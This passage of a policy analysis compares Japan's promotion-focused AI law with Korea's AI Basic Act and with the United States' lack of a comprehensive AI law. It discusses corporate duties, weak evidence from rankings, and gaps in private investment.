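Japan's AI law contains many of the same provisions as the promotional half of Korea's. According to a summary by Japan's Cabinet Office, the prime minister leads a strategy headquarters that includes every cabinet minister, and the government must adopt a basic plan for AI. The law covers research, shared facilities, education and international rules. The government said the law was needed because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and many people were anxious about the technology.

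Japan differs in how it treats companies, which have to cooperate with government policy. The state can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then offer guidance and advice. Otherwise, Japan relies on its criminal law and existing rules for each industry. A Japanese company that sells hiring software does not have to keep the file of risk plans and explanations that Korea requires.

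Japan requires a national plan and puts its leader in charge of AI without placing detailed duties on companies. Korea could also have passed its promotion provisions alone, but it chose to combine them with regulation. ITIF is right that each half can affect the other, but lawmakers can still change them separately within the single statute. The Assembly has already amended the promotion provisions without rewriting the duties, and it could do the reverse.

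The two countries' results are poor evidence of how well their laws work. Korea had stronger models in summer 2026 and ranked nine places above Japan in IMD's comparison that November, but by then Japan's law had been in force for about a year and a half and Korea's for less than a year. Korea's lead in models came from companies that had started work before either law applied. The two countries also differ in their chip industries, their languages and how much their governments spend on AI.

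The United States leads the world in AI without a comprehensive law like the AI Basic Act, so a country doesn't need one to lead. In December 2024 the Korean ministry cited President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence that leading countries were preparing rules. The United States has since revoked that order, as 양 notes, and American companies have stayed ahead.

The United States has no general AI law to help companies predict what the government will do, but the government still intervenes in the industry. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Korean developers at least have a published list of duties and a maximum fine. If predictable rules attract investment, this could be an advantage for Korea, but predictability is clearly not the main thing investors look for. In 2024 they put more than eighty times as much money into private American AI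 companies as into Korean ones.

That gap in funding also limits what Korea can learn from the American example. American companies have so much private money that they can train leading models without a national plan or a state fund. Korean startups can't count on that much private funding, so government support may matter much more in Korea than in the United States. That support would have to come from the yearly budget with or without the Act.
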